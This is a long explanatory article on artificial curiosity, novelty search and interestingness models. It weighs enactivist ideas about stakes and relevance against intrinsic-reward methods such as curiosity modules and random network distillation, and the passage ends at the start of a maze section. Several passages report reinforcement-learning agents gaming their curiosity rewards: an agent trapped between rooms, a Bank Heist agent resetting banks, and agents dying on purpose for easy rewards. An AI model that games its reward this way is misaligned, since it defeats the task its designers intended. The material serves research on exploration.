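# Artificial curiosity, novelty search and interestingness models as substitutes for having something at stake

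## What it is to have something at stake, and what might replace it

Artificial curiosity, novelty search and interestingness models are artificial intelligence techniques that use a computed judgement, instead of an objective written by an engineer, to choose what a system should do. An artificially curious agent receives reward for learning something or for encountering something it failed to predict. Novelty search, which comes from evolutionary computing, keeps candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. An interestingness model is a component, now often a large language model, that judges which tasks or ideas are worth pursuing.

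Animals and even bacteria act without anyone setting them a goal. Philosophers and cognitive scientists in the enactive tradition hold that an organism can sort what matters from what does not because it can fail and die. It has something at stake, meaning that it stands to lose something, by its own standards, if it acts badly. Present machines do not obviously stand to lose anything. Whether a computed signal can guide a machine as stakes guide an organism is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, and the two are easy to confuse.

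### The relevance problem

A household robot with a few hundred thousand facts in its memory is in a kitchen when the kettle begins to whistle. Nearly everything it knows, such as the age of the house, the price of the floor tiles and where the cat is sleeping, is irrelevant to what it should do next. But the cat's position matters a good deal if it is sleeping against the hob, so the programmers could not have excluded facts about cats in advance. Nor can the robot check every fact in its memory, because the kettle will boil dry long before it finishes.

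The relevance of a fact, object or task is its bearing on what a system should attend to or do now, and the relevance problem is how to find what is relevant without checking everything. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022) describe the problem similarly in *The Problem of Meaning*, noting that everything the system knows is possibly relevant. They count the frame problem and the symbol grounding problem, both discussed in the philosophy of AI, as other names for it.

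The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that giving a robot rules about relevance would not enable it to tell which facts are relevant, and Froese and Ziemke (2009) take up his argument in *Enactive artificial intelligence*. The robot can't use a fact until something marks it as relevant. But a rule that marks relevance is itself another fact, so the robot then needs a way to determine when that rule applies.

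From the late 1980s, roboticists such as Rodney Brooks gave up detailed internal models and instead let robots respond to the world directly, through a closed loop of sensors and motors. Froese and Ziemke credit this work with real gains, since a robot that senses the world directly has no stored picture to go out of date. But they deny that the loop gives the robot any perspective from which one thing matters more than another. A thermostat also works in a closed loop, but the householder chooses the temperature it maintains.

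### How an organism comes by a standard

Enactivists build their account from the organisation of a single cell. The cell's metabolism makes its membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism from diffusing into the surrounding water, so neither would last without the other. This is an example of operational closure, in which each process in a network enables at least one other and depends on at least one other.

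Such a network is also precarious, meaning that its parts and organisation break down unless its own activity keeps renewing them. A cell that does nothing falls apart, while a robot with a flat battery remains the same robot. Froese and Ziemke take this contrast from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who observed that a feedback mechanism exists whether it is running or at rest, while an organism has to keep going to exist. They call the organism's mode of existence "being by doing". Enactivists say that a system has autonomy when it is both operationally closed and precarious, which is a far stronger notion than the one in "autonomous vehicle".

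Autonomy gives a network a crude first norm, by which whatever preserves the network is good for it and whatever destroys it is bad. Froese and Ziemke point out that this norm has no degrees, and that nothing is ever bad from the network's own perspective, because once the network is destroyed there is nothing left for the event to have been bad for. A cell with autonomy alone could drift towards starvation without any stage being worse for it than any other.

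To get degrees of better and worse, enactivists add adaptivity, a notion from a 2005 paper by Ezequiel Di Paolo. He calls the range of states that a system can survive its viability set. Near the edge of that set, an adaptive system distinguishes tendencies that carry it towards the edge from those that carry it away, and acts to slow or reverse the dangerous ones. Direction matters as well as position, so two cells with the same low store of energy are in different situations if one store is filling and the other draining. On Froese and Ziemke's reading, a cell can tell the difference just by monitoring how much effort its own regulation takes, without an independent view of its surroundings.

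The stock example is a bacterium that swims towards compounds it can metabolise and away from compounds that inhibit its metabolism. Sugar is chemically a molecule like any other, but it is food for the bacterium because the bacterium would fall apart without a supply. Swimming towards sugar counts as doing well for the same reason, whether or not anyone is observing it. Kiverstein and colleagues base their answer to the relevance problem on this. They argue that an organism's needs already determine what is relevant in the world it meets, so it does not have to add relevance to neutral information. Unlike the kitchen robot, such an agent never faces an unsorted list.

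That is far from the case of a bacterium, which can do only a few things and has no store of facts to search. Kiverstein and colleagues try to connect the two cases through habits. A habit such as smoking, or drinking coffee first thing in the morning, sustains itself. The neural, muscular and environmental processes behind it stay stable only if the person performs it regularly, and it dies out if they stop. So a habit is closed and precarious in its own right, and it gives the agent a second source of norms, which need not serve survival and may well work against it. Engineers who cannot build a robot with a metabolism might still build one that acquires habits, and situations would then be better or worse for that robot depending on whether they let its habits continue.

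Kiverstein and colleagues hypothesize that such an agent will typically not run into ill-defined problems. This is the weakest part of the argument, because a whistling kettle in an unfamiliar kitchen engages several habits at once, and something still has to determine which of them suits the situation.

A more basic doubt is whether precariousness yields purposes at all. *Living systems*, which compares enactivism with its parent theory, autopoiesis (literally "self-production"), accepts that organisms have a dynamic, reciprocal relation with their environments but denies that this justifies the enactivists' talk of purposes. One can list everything that keeps a cell going and everything that would stop it without saying that the cell is concerned about either. Froese and Ziemke concede much of this. They grant in a footnote that the grounding of meaning in metabolism does not follow by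 logical necessity, and ask readers to judge it by the coherence it brings to the theory. They also present autonomy and adaptivity as necessary for agency but decline to call them sufficient. So the enactive account is better read as a proposal about what it is to have a concern than as a proof that machines lack one.

### Letting a computed signal do the selecting

The rival proposal doesn't require an organism. The agent acts, observes the result and computes a number from its experience, and a learning algorithm makes behaviour that raises the number more likely to recur. The agent never has to work out which of its facts are relevant. Features of the world that make no difference to the number stop affecting its behaviour.

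In machine learning, such a number is called an intrinsic reward if it comes from the agent's own learning or experience rather than its success at a set task. One kind, prediction-error curiosity, gives the agent more reward the worse it predicted what happened next. Another, learning progress, rewards change in the agent's predictions or success rate. A third, empowerment, rewards the agent according to how much its actions can influence what it will later sense.

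In *Addressing the “Why?” in Computational Creativity*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton discuss *Curious Whispers*, a 2010 project by Rob Saunders and colleagues in which a society of simple robots make tunes and listen to one another. Each robot works out how new a tune is relative to those it has heard, then uses a Wundt curve to turn that novelty into a level of interest. The curve is low at both ends and high in the middle, so the robots seek out tunes that are neither too familiar nor too strange. If the other robots' tunes are not interesting enough, a robot makes its own. The designers chose the curve but did not tell the robots which tunes were good.

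That choice is easy to miss because "intrinsic" has two senses. Psychologists use it to describe a person's reasons for acting. Guckelsberger and colleagues quote the standard definition, from Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, on which intrinsic motivation means doing an activity "for its inherent satisfaction rather than for some separable consequence". A child damming a gutter with leaves is an example. In machine learning, the word means that the program computes the number guiding the agent from the agent's own sensing and acting, with no outside score. A designer has still decided which quantity to compute, usually to get the agent to explore. An agent can therefore be intrinsically motivated in the engineer's sense without doing anything for its own sake.

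Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why an agent should look for new stimuli when it could hide in a dark room. An animal's needs can explain why it does, but the researchers can find no connection between the continued existence of the robots in *Curious Whispers* and hearing moderately novel tunes. They also imagine questioning The Painting Fool, Colton's portrait-painting program, on condition that it answers truthfully. It would say that it painted the sitter that way because a newspaper article had set its simulated mood, that it was reading the newspaper because its programmer told it to, and that the programmer wanted it to have a backstory so that it would appear more creative. Letting the program generate its own colour preferences only postpones the problem, because someone can then ask where the procedure for generating them came from.

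Froese and Ziemke make a similar complaint about a robot, described by Domenico Parisi, with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs shape what the robot does, but it would do exactly the same things if they were labelled "A" and "B", which suggests that only the labels connect them to hunger and thirst. In their view a built-in value signal only makes the path from sensors to motors more complicated.

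This argument may prove too much, because children don't choose to be curious either; evolution and upbringing make them so. If a machine's standard cannot be its own because it came from outside, it is hard to see how a child's can be the child's own. An enactivist can reasonably reply that a standard belongs to a system when the system's continued existence depends on it, regardless of where the standard came from. But this reply drops the objection that a designer wrote the reward and relies entirely on a different one, that nothing depends on the reward for the agent.

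### Open-endedness, and who is watching

People who build these signals usually want a process that keeps producing things worth having, not just a busy agent. They call this property open-endedness. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a system as open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if and only if the sequence of artefacts it produces is both novel and learnable.

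The system produces artefacts $X_1, X_2, \dots$ over time. These might be designs, proofs or successive versions of a game-playing program. The observer has a statistical model, built from the artefacts up to time $t$, and uses it to predict a later artefact $X_T$. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the loss, meaning how bad that prediction turns out to be. The system shows novelty when

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

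In words: freeze the observer's model at any moment, and however badly it predicts some later artefact, one that it predicts even worse is still to come. The system is learnable when

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)],$$

so that an observer who has seen more of the history always predicts better. Taken literally these are demanding conditions. If the loss ever reaches its maximum possible value, for instance, nothing later can exceed it and novelty fails.

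Novelty and learnability each exclude something that the other condition allows. A television showing random static is learnable for a while, because the observer gets steadily better at estimating the distribution of the noise, but after that it offers nothing new. If someone keeps switching the television to an arbitrary new channel, every switch brings novelty, but past viewing never helps the observer predict the next channel.

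Every part of the definition depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could not learn the principles behind them. A student of aerospace engineering would find them both novel and learnable. A superintelligent alien could analyse them easily and might find nothing new. The sequence of designs is therefore open-ended only for the student. Interestingness enters the formulas only through the observer's choice of loss function, which determines which features of an artefact are worth predicting. The one restriction is that the observer must fix the loss before knowing anything about the system, because otherwise it could discard the artefacts and make up better ones.

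Under this definition, worth is judged from an observer's position, not the system's. Biological evolution and computer programs can both satisfy it, and neither of its conditions depends on whether the producer of the artefacts has anything to lose. Hughes and colleagues ask what is worth learning for someone watching the system, which is separate from the enactivist's question of what matters to the agent.

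For AI research they regard humans as the most important observers, since the aim is to produce things of value to people. They also expect models trained on vast amounts of human data to have captured human notions of what is interesting. Borrowed relevance is a standard of what matters that a system takes from human text, ratings or design. Systems need such a standard because, as Zhang, Lehman and colleagues note in *OMNI*, countless dull tasks, such as minor variations on what an agent has already done, remain even after filtering for tasks it can currently learn. But borrowed relevance depends on human precedent, the existing examples, ratings, texts and designs that show what is worth doing in a kind of situation. It is unclear what a system could borrow once there are no more precedents to draw on.

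### Two claims that come apart

Saying that curiosity or an interestingness model can replace having something at stake could mean two things. The performance claim is that such a signal can select well where there is no human precedent. The source claim is that whatever the signal selects matters to the system itself because the signal selected it.

The performance claim could be true while the source claim is false. Hughes and colleagues describe AdA, an agent that learns in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants. An automatic procedure picks its training tasks by their potential for learning. No person ranked 25 billion tasks, and yet over the course of training the agent acquired skills that carried over to an ever wider set of environments held back from it. Novelty levelled off after about a month, which they put down to the limited richness of the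 task space and the size of the agent's network. Nothing in this gives a reason to think that AdA would have been any the worse, from its own point of view, for a month of dull tasks. (It is not a severe test of the performance claim, because people designed the space from which the procedure picked.)

A system could also have something at stake and still choose badly. Suppose engineers build the robot that Kiverstein and colleagues have in mind, and it falls into a self-sustaining habit of circling a lamp. If the enactive account is right, the lamp matters to the robot, but it does not follow that anyone should let the robot choose a research programme. Smokers are in a similar position, since their habit gives them a norm that is fully their own but directs them to the wrong thing. Even organisms that cope inventively with new dangers may do nothing that people would recognise as a good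 choice. Guckelsberger and colleagues suggest this when they argue that humans will tend to misjudge creativity in systems whose bodies, and therefore whose values, are very unlike ours.

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, make a related distinction between functionalist and ontological creativity. Functionalist creativity depends on whether the product is new, surprising and valuable. Ontological creativity concerns the process, the person and the social setting behind the product, so it is broader than the source claim. They argue that agents built on language models have functionalist creativity, though not its highest form, and lack key aspects of ontological creativity. One of their arguments bears directly on the performance claim. A model that predicts human text, they say, works within the space of what humans have already thought, so it can combine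 and explore but cannot transform. This seems too quick, because they make an exception for models that further training has pushed away from the human pattern, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how to test for transformation systematically.

The two claims would be linked again if an agent needed stakes to select well. Some of the enactive literature leans towards this view, treating the long difficulty of engineering sensitivity to context as evidence that machines lack what organisms have. But Froese and Ziemke also grant that robotics has modelled the function of significance, at least in part, without producing a system for which anything is significant. If that partial model can be extended without limit, the performance claim stands and the enactive objection concerns only the source. If progress stops where designers and human examples stop supplying guidance, the enactivists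 will have been right about performance as well. Experiments can provide evidence on this question, but much less on the source claim, since an agent with no concerns might still choose superbly.

Three questions help to keep the claims separate. Who or what set the standard by which the system selects? What does the system select by that standard where there is no human precedent? What happens to the system if it selects badly? Saunders and colleagues set the standard for the tune-making robots when they chose the curve. The robots select tunes of middling novelty, including tunes that no person has ever rated and that may not be good. A robot that spends its day on dull tunes is no closer to breaking down than one that does not. The bacterium's own organisation, shaped by evolution, sets its standard. The bacterium selects food by that standard and dies if it selects badly.

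Software that chooses badly can face consequences. An evolutionary algorithm deletes most of the candidates it generates, and a laboratory will retire an agent that explores poorly. Froese and Ziemke use an example to show why this does not yet give the system a stake. A robot moves about on a table without falling off, and the experimenter adds a rule that it must also keep to one half of the table. Crossing the line is now a failure, and the experimenter may switch the robot off for it, but the line makes no difference to the robot. On the enactive account, deletion would count as a loss for the system only if its own activity kept it in existence and it could register the approach of the end and act against it.

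## Rewarding prediction error: video games and the noisy television

The oldest form of artificial curiosity rewards an agent for failing to predict what it will see next. In *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber dates his first version to 1990. The idea drew wide interest in 2017 and 2018, when researchers at Berkeley, OpenAI and Edinburgh used it to train agents on video games, often without rewarding them for their score. Their experiments bear on the performance claim because nobody told the agents what to do, but people had designed every game, which complicates the result.

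### The curiosity module

A video game usually rewards the player with points, but points can be rare. An agent that presses buttons at random may never score, and then its reinforcement learning algorithm has no rewarded actions to reinforce. Prediction error can serve as a reward at every step. Because predictions improve with practice, familiar parts of the game gradually stop yielding reward, and the agent moves on to others.

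Predicting whole screens works badly, though. In *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) imagine an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. It can't predict where each leaf will be, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. They wanted the reward to depend only on things the agent controls and things that can affect it, such as a car with another driver.

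Their intrinsic curiosity module does this with three neural networks. An encoder turns each screen $s_t$ into a list of 288 numbers, called its features and written $\phi(s_t)$. An inverse model takes the features of two successive screens and predicts which action $a_t$ the agent took between them. Training the encoder and the inverse model together pushes the features towards whatever helps to identify the action. If the agent moved left, the walls shift across the screen, so the features have to register the walls. The leaves give no clue to the action, so nothing in the training favours features that register them. A forward model then takes the current features and the action and predicts the next features, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The reward is the forward model's squared error,

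$$r_t^i = \frac{\eta}{2}\left\|\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})-\phi(s_{t+1})\right\|_2^2,$$

where $\eta$ is a constant that sets the scale. The inverse model does not appear in the formula, but without it the encoder could give every screen the same features, which would make prediction perfect and the reward zero.

This is a small mechanical answer to the relevance problem. A feature of the world is relevant if it helps identify the agent's last action. This criterion doesn't deliver everything Pathak and colleagues wanted from it. A car may be about to run the agent over, but seeing the car doesn't help work out which button the agent pressed. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that Pathak co-wrote, acknowledges that such features may omit important things the agent cannot immediately affect.

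Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room map from the shooting game *Doom*, where the game's only reward was one point for finding a vest. When the agents started 270 steps from the vest, the curious agent learned to find it in every run and the agent without curiosity never did. From 350 steps away, the curious agent succeeded in 66 per cent of runs (presumably two out of three, since each method had three runs), while a version that predicted raw pixels never succeeded. Filling 40 per cent of the picture with random static did not hurt the curious agent's performance but badly impaired the pixel version. Agents rewarded with random numbers instead of prediction errors never reached the vest.

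In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent that received no reward from the game still crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level and learned to dodge and kill enemies along the way.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, give several reasons why prediction error can be high. The agent may have seen few similar screens, which is a good reason to explore. But the outcome may also be random, or the predictor may lack information or be too simple for the problem. In those cases the error will stay high however long the agent looks.

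Their method avoids predicting the future at all. It uses a target network with random weights that nobody ever trains, so that it turns each screen $x$ into an arbitrary but constant list of numbers $f(x)$. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the screens the agent has visited. The reward is the error that remains:

$$r = \big\|\hat f(x) - f(x)\big\|^2.$$

The target's numbers are arbitrary, but the error in predicting them is still a rough measure of how unfamiliar a screen is, because a neural network does well on inputs similar to those it has trained on and worse on others. The error does not come from chance, because the target always gives the same output for the same screen.

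The method became known for its results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and crosses 24 rooms of traps on the first level. The game's rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards*, DQN, the algorithm that started the work on Atari games, scored 0 per cent of the human average on this game. The table gives mean scores at the end of training on four games. All three agents received the game's points, and two also received a curiosity bonus.

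| Game | Points plus distillation error | Points plus error in predicting the next screen | Points only | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 400 | 2,497 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 1,712 | 0 | 1,188 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 33 | 105 | 69,571 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

Burda and colleagues believed they were the first to beat the human average on *Montezuma's Revenge* without using human demonstrations or the game's internal state. In one long run, their agent visited all 24 rooms, completed the level and scored 17,500 points. An agent rewarded only for distillation error, not for points, found more than half the rooms, and 21 in one run.

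The agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next screen scored 400 in the table, worse than the agent with no curiosity, because it kept going back and forth between two rooms. To stop agents memorising a fixed sequence of moves, the researchers had made the game sometimes repeat the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. At the boundary between the rooms, the agent therefore could not predict which room it would be in next, and it was rewarded for those errors.

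Distillation has its own limit in the same game. The level has four keys and six doors, any key opens any door, and opening a door uses up the key. The last room lies behind two doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors shut. The bonus helped the agent decide whether to touch a nearby object, but it gave too little incentive to save keys, and the agent rarely stumbled on that strategy.

Both methods are now part of the field's history, though researchers still use them as components. In *URLB*, Laskin, Yarats and colleagues (2021) compared the two with six other intrinsic rewards as preparation for controlling simulated walkers and a robotic arm, and found that none of the eight solved the benchmark. *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023) describes a MuZero-type agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and receives a modified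 distillation error as its intrinsic reward. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) presents a newer, related method and identifies a serious drawback in the original distillation method, whose reward disappears over time as the predictor generalises. The most prominent agents of 2026 run on language models, and whether those are curious in this sense is a separate question.

### Fifty-four environments and no score

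In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues ran agents driven only by curiosity in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of *Pong* in which the agent controlled both paddles, two physics simulations and two three-dimensional mazes. The agents got no reward from the games' scores, which the researchers used only afterwards to measure the agents' performance.

Curious agents outscored an agent acting at random in 75 per cent of the Atari games when they used the features from Pathak's module, and in 70 per cent when they used features from an untrained random network. Random play is easy to beat, but some of the agents did much better than that. With 2,048 copies of the game running in parallel, the *Mario* agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The two-paddle *Pong* agent produced rallies so long that the game software reached a limit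 and began cycling through background colours. In one of the physics simulations, an ant-like robot began to move in a way that resembled walking.

Burda and colleagues suggest that an agent never rewarded for scoring still collects points because of how people design games. Game designers are good at leading players through a task gradually, and they keep players going with new things to see. In *Mario*, the new scenery is always further along the level, which is where the player is supposed to go. In *Breakout*, each brick that the ball destroys leaves a more complicated wall, so an agent that keeps finding surprises also keeps scoring.

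On this reading, the experiment removed the score but left human precedent in the layout of the environment. In *Bowling*, for example, the curious agent played better than agents trained directly on a clipped version of the score. OpenAI thinks this is because the scoreboard flashes after a strike in a hard-to-predict way. A designer presumably added the flashing to tell human players that they had done well, and the curious agent saw it too, although it never received any points.

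If this reading is right, curiosity should stop producing points wherever novelty and the designer's purpose diverge, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, curious agents could do worse than random play. In ordinary *Pong* against the built-in opponent, the curious agent tried to prolong the game rather than win it. An agent can also score well while exploring less. *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2021) describes such a case in *Bank Heist*, in which the player drives a getaway car around a maze robbing banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves the maze and comes back. A curious agent learned to leave and return repeatedly, dropping dynamite as it went. It scored well because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but it covered less and less of the maze as its score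 rose.

This does not prove that designers caused the alignment. A proper test would alter the games, for instance by putting the most varied scenery in dead ends, and check whether the scores collapsed. Burda and colleagues did not run such a test, and they offer the explanation as something their results suggest. The ant-like robot walked even though nobody had arranged surprises for it to follow, which counts against the strongest version of the explanation, that everything useful came from a designer's arrangement. This is weak evidence, however, because the researchers could not easily measure the robot's exploration and refer readers to a video.

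The agents did more than follow instructions, but the games' designers had already decided what was worth reaching in each level. Success in a game is little evidence of how well an agent would choose what to pursue where no person had made those decisions. So these results support the performance claim less than the phrase "no reward" suggests.

### What happens when the agent dies

The on-screen characters these agents control die constantly, though most of the agents learn to prevent some of these deaths. Whether this amounts to a primitive stake depends on how the learning algorithm treats the end of a game.

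A reinforcement learning algorithm estimates the value of a situation as the sum of the future rewards it expects, with later rewards counting for less. Normally the sum stops at "game over", so an agent that dies loses any rewards that might have followed. In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed this cut-off because it reveals information about the task. In *Breakout*, they point out, an agent that got one point for every step it stayed alive and nothing for dying would score highly in the game. Without the cut-off, dying takes the agent to the opening screen and the sum continues, so death is "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is ...".

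Suppose carrying on is worth 10 units of future curiosity reward and starting again is worth 8. Ignoring the discount for delay, an agent loses 10 units by dying with the cut-off and 2 without it. If starting again were worth 12, an agent without the cut-off would gain 2 units by dying.

In the distillation paper, Burda and colleagues also removed the cut-off for the curiosity reward. They kept it for the game's points, because otherwise an agent could pick up an easy reward near the beginning, die on purpose and repeat. They imagine a player called Alice attempting a difficult jump towards what may be a secret room. If a failed jump ended everything for her, she would be too cautious to try it, but failing only means she has to replay the early part of the game, which by now is dull. Among their agents trained without points, those with the cut-off explored fewer rooms. For those agents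 death was a total loss, which is the nearest thing in these experiments to the organism's situation.

In the large-scale study, Burda and colleagues say the agents avoid death because it returns them to a familiar start, and the design leaves little room for another reason. The reward doesn't depend directly on survival, so death can lower the total only by leading to screens that the agent predicts better than the ones it would otherwise have seen. The reason is less clear for the 2017 *Mario* agent. Pathak and colleagues describe it as receiving no further rewards once it fell into a pit and died, which suggests that their algorithm still cut off rewards at death. The agent may therefore have learned to dodge enemies either because death ended its rewards or because it led back to a familiar start.

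None of these papers tested what happens when death sends the agent somewhere unfamiliar. The *Bank Heist* result comes close to such a test, though it wasn't designed as one. Leaving the maze reset the banks unpredictably, and the agent left as often as it could. A curious agent would probably walk into the first enemy it met in *Mario* if each death led to a newly generated level.

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the distillation reward often spiked when the agent lost a life. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often jumped back and forth over a moving skull or stepped in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that dangerous positions stay rewarding because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. An adaptive organism near the edge of its viability set acts to get away from the edge, whereas this agent stayed near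 danger because dangerous positions were unfamiliar.

Judged by its reward, the agent does lose something when it dies, just as Alice does, but it loses only an opportunity. Its networks survive and keep learning, including from the death. Agents designed to stay alive are a different case.

One result looks a little more like precariousness. Pathak and colleagues took an agent trained on the first level of *Mario* and continued training it on the third, where it soon reached a point it could not pass. Everything before that point was familiar, so its reward fell almost to zero and its skill decayed. The average distance it covered dropped from 319 to about 98. The researchers loosely compare this to boredom. But a living cell falls apart if it stops being active, whereas this agent deteriorated because training continued and would have kept its skill if training had stopped.

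### The noisy television

The agent stuck between two rooms had run into the noisy-television problem, the best-known difficulty with prediction-error curiosity. Random static is always unpredictable, so an agent rewarded for prediction error should watch a screen of it for ever. OpenAI compares such an agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

Burda and colleagues tested the noisy television problem in a maze of nine rooms, with a single reward in the room furthest from the start. Agents trained on that reward alone never found it, whereas agents with added curiosity typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently if they trained for long enough.

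Pathak's module had coped with static in *Doom*, where the static was unrelated to the agent's actions. In the maze, the agent could change the television's channel. A channel change is strong evidence that the agent has just pressed the button, so the features the inverse model learns now include the television. Restricting curiosity to what the agent can affect does not help when the agent can produce randomness at will.

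A small example shows where the reward goes wrong. An agent can look at any of three screens. The first shows a fixed picture that it already predicts perfectly, the second shows a pattern of zeros and ones that it can learn, and the third shows tosses of a fair coin, with tails coded as 0 and heads as 1. The best prediction for the coin is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the squared error is always 0.25. For the pattern, suppose the probability the agent gives the correct digit starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.6, then 0.8, then 1.

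| Look | Error on picture | Error on pattern | Error on coin | Fall in error on pattern | Fall in error on coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | – | – |
| 2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0 |

If reward is prediction error, the pattern and the coin give equal reward at the first look, and the coin gives more at every later look. If reward is the fall in error, the pattern gives the most reward at every step through the fourth look, after which none of the screens gives any.

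### Rewarding improvement

The right-hand columns follow Schmidhuber's 1991 proposal, made a year after his first curious agent. He writes that the original design had optimistically assumed that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high. The revised design instead rewarded expected improvement, using a second model that learned to predict changes in the predictor. Static sent the predictor wildly varying signals, but these caused little net change in its settings over time, and the second model could learn that.

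He later generalised the idea from prediction to compression. The agent stores its whole history of observations $h$ and looks for shorter ways to encode it. If its old method needed $C_{\text{old}}(h)$ bits and its new one needs $C_{\text{new}}(h)$, the reward is the number of bits saved:

$$r = C_{\text{old}}(h) - C_{\text{new}}(h).$$

Schmidhuber calls data beautiful to an observer when it has a short encoding for that observer, and interesting while the encoding is still getting shorter. For example, someone who has recorded the fall of many apples can greatly shorten the record by replacing most of it with the law of gravity and a few starting positions. A dark room is boring because the agent can already compress it almost completely, while a screen of white noise is boring because the agent can never compress it.

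This gives a practical answer to Guckelsberger and colleagues' worry about an agent that hides in a dark room, since the agent would get no reward there, but it does not show that the darkness would be bad for the agent. Schmidhuber justifies curiosity mainly by its use for other things. He argues that a better explanation of the past should help with whatever tasks come later, so building the drive in from the start saves computation. He adds that this ignores the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

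What counts as noise also depends on the learner. The digits of $\pi$ appear random under any simple statistical method, yet a short program generates all of them. An agent that cannot discover such programs will treat the digits as noise and ignore them.

The harder problem is measuring improvement. Suppose the agent's prediction for the coin has drifted to 0.6. The squared error is 0.36 on tails and 0.16 on heads, so tails followed by heads looks like progress of 0.20, more than the pattern ever offers. The agent has to average over many looks to tell luck from learning, but in a video game it almost never sees exactly the same screen twice. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress was known, and Burda and colleagues gave the computation such measures require as a reason for developing distillation instead.

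### Other ways round the television

Distillation handles the coin easily because the coin screen has only two pictures, and the predictor soon learns the target's output for both. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the method is still vulnerable to the noisy television, although OpenAI had called it immune. They gave agents in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* an action that replaced the next frame with randomly chosen photographs, and the distillation agents got stuck taking that action, as did those using Pathak's module. Distillation gives the predictor a target that isn't random, but it still rewards unfamiliar screens, so a television with enough channels keeps producing reward.

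Another approach, called "Disagreement" in Laskin and colleagues' comparison, trains several predictors and rewards the agent where their predictions differ. Predictors trained on little of the pattern will give different predictions, but after enough training on the coin they should all predict 0.5. The reward then disappears, even though each prediction is still off by 0.5 every time. The drawback is having to train several models instead of one.

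Mavor-Parker and colleagues wanted to manage with a single network. Theirs predicts the next screen and also how far out that prediction is likely to be because of chance, known as aleatoric uncertainty. In simplified form, the reward is

$$r = (\text{error})^2 - \eta\,\hat\sigma^2,$$

where $\hat\sigma^2$ is the predicted variance and $\eta$ sets how much of it to subtract. For the coin, with $\eta = 1$, this comes to $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$. The network could in principle excuse every failure by predicting a huge variance, so its training penalises high variance as well as error.

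In simple grid worlds of four and six rooms, a switchable television greatly reduced the number of places an ordinary curious agent visited but hardly affected the new agent. The new agent also did best of the four methods compared in *Mario* and *Space Invaders* when the photographs were present. Without the photographs, distillation and Pathak's module still did better, though that comparison is a little unfair because the new agent was predicting raw pixels. In *Bank Heist*, a version built on Pathak's features stopped resetting the banks and explored more of the maze, but scored poorly.

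A more troubling limitation is that estimates of chance can be unreliable on inputs unlike the network's training data, and a curious agent seeks out such inputs. If the agent wrongly attributes its ignorance to chance, it will turn away from something it could have learned. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say that some randomness in the agent's choices offset it in practice.

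### Learnable and trivial

Even a perfect solution to the noisy television would only separate what an agent can learn from what it cannot. Suppose a fourth screen shows whether a fire is spreading through the building, and the agent's errors on it fall from 0.25 to 0.16, 0.04 and 0, as they did for the pattern. If the agent is rewarded for learning progress, it gets the same reward from both screens at every look.

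The agent will not run out of patterns either. There are more than a million different strings of twenty zeros and ones, and a screen could repeat one until the agent had learned it. Changing to another string would then bring the reward back. Rewarding compression progress doesn't prevent this, because any string that repeats often enough has a short encoding. An agent could spend its whole existence learning such strings and keep earning reward. This problem led Zhang and colleagues to combine learning progress with a language model's judgement of which tasks are interesting.

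## Rewarding novelty: a robot in a maze with no goal

Novelty search breeds a population of candidates and selects those that do something new, whether or not they are better at anything. It does not reward prediction error or learning. In its best-known test, Lehman and Stanley (2011, *Abandoning Objectives*) evolved simulated robots to get through a maze without rewarding any of them for approaching the exit.

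### When getting closer is a mistake

An evolutionary algorithm normally scores each candidate with a fitness function, which measures how close the candidate is to an objective. The best scorers reproduce, with small random changes called mutations. This works badly when the route to the objective passes through candidates that score poorly. Lehman and Stanley compare this problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips a finger at each end. To escape, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which seems to make matters worse, because the obvious move of pulling them apart doesn't work. They call such an intermediate step a stepping stone, and they call a problem deceptive when its fitness function steers the search away from the stepping stones.

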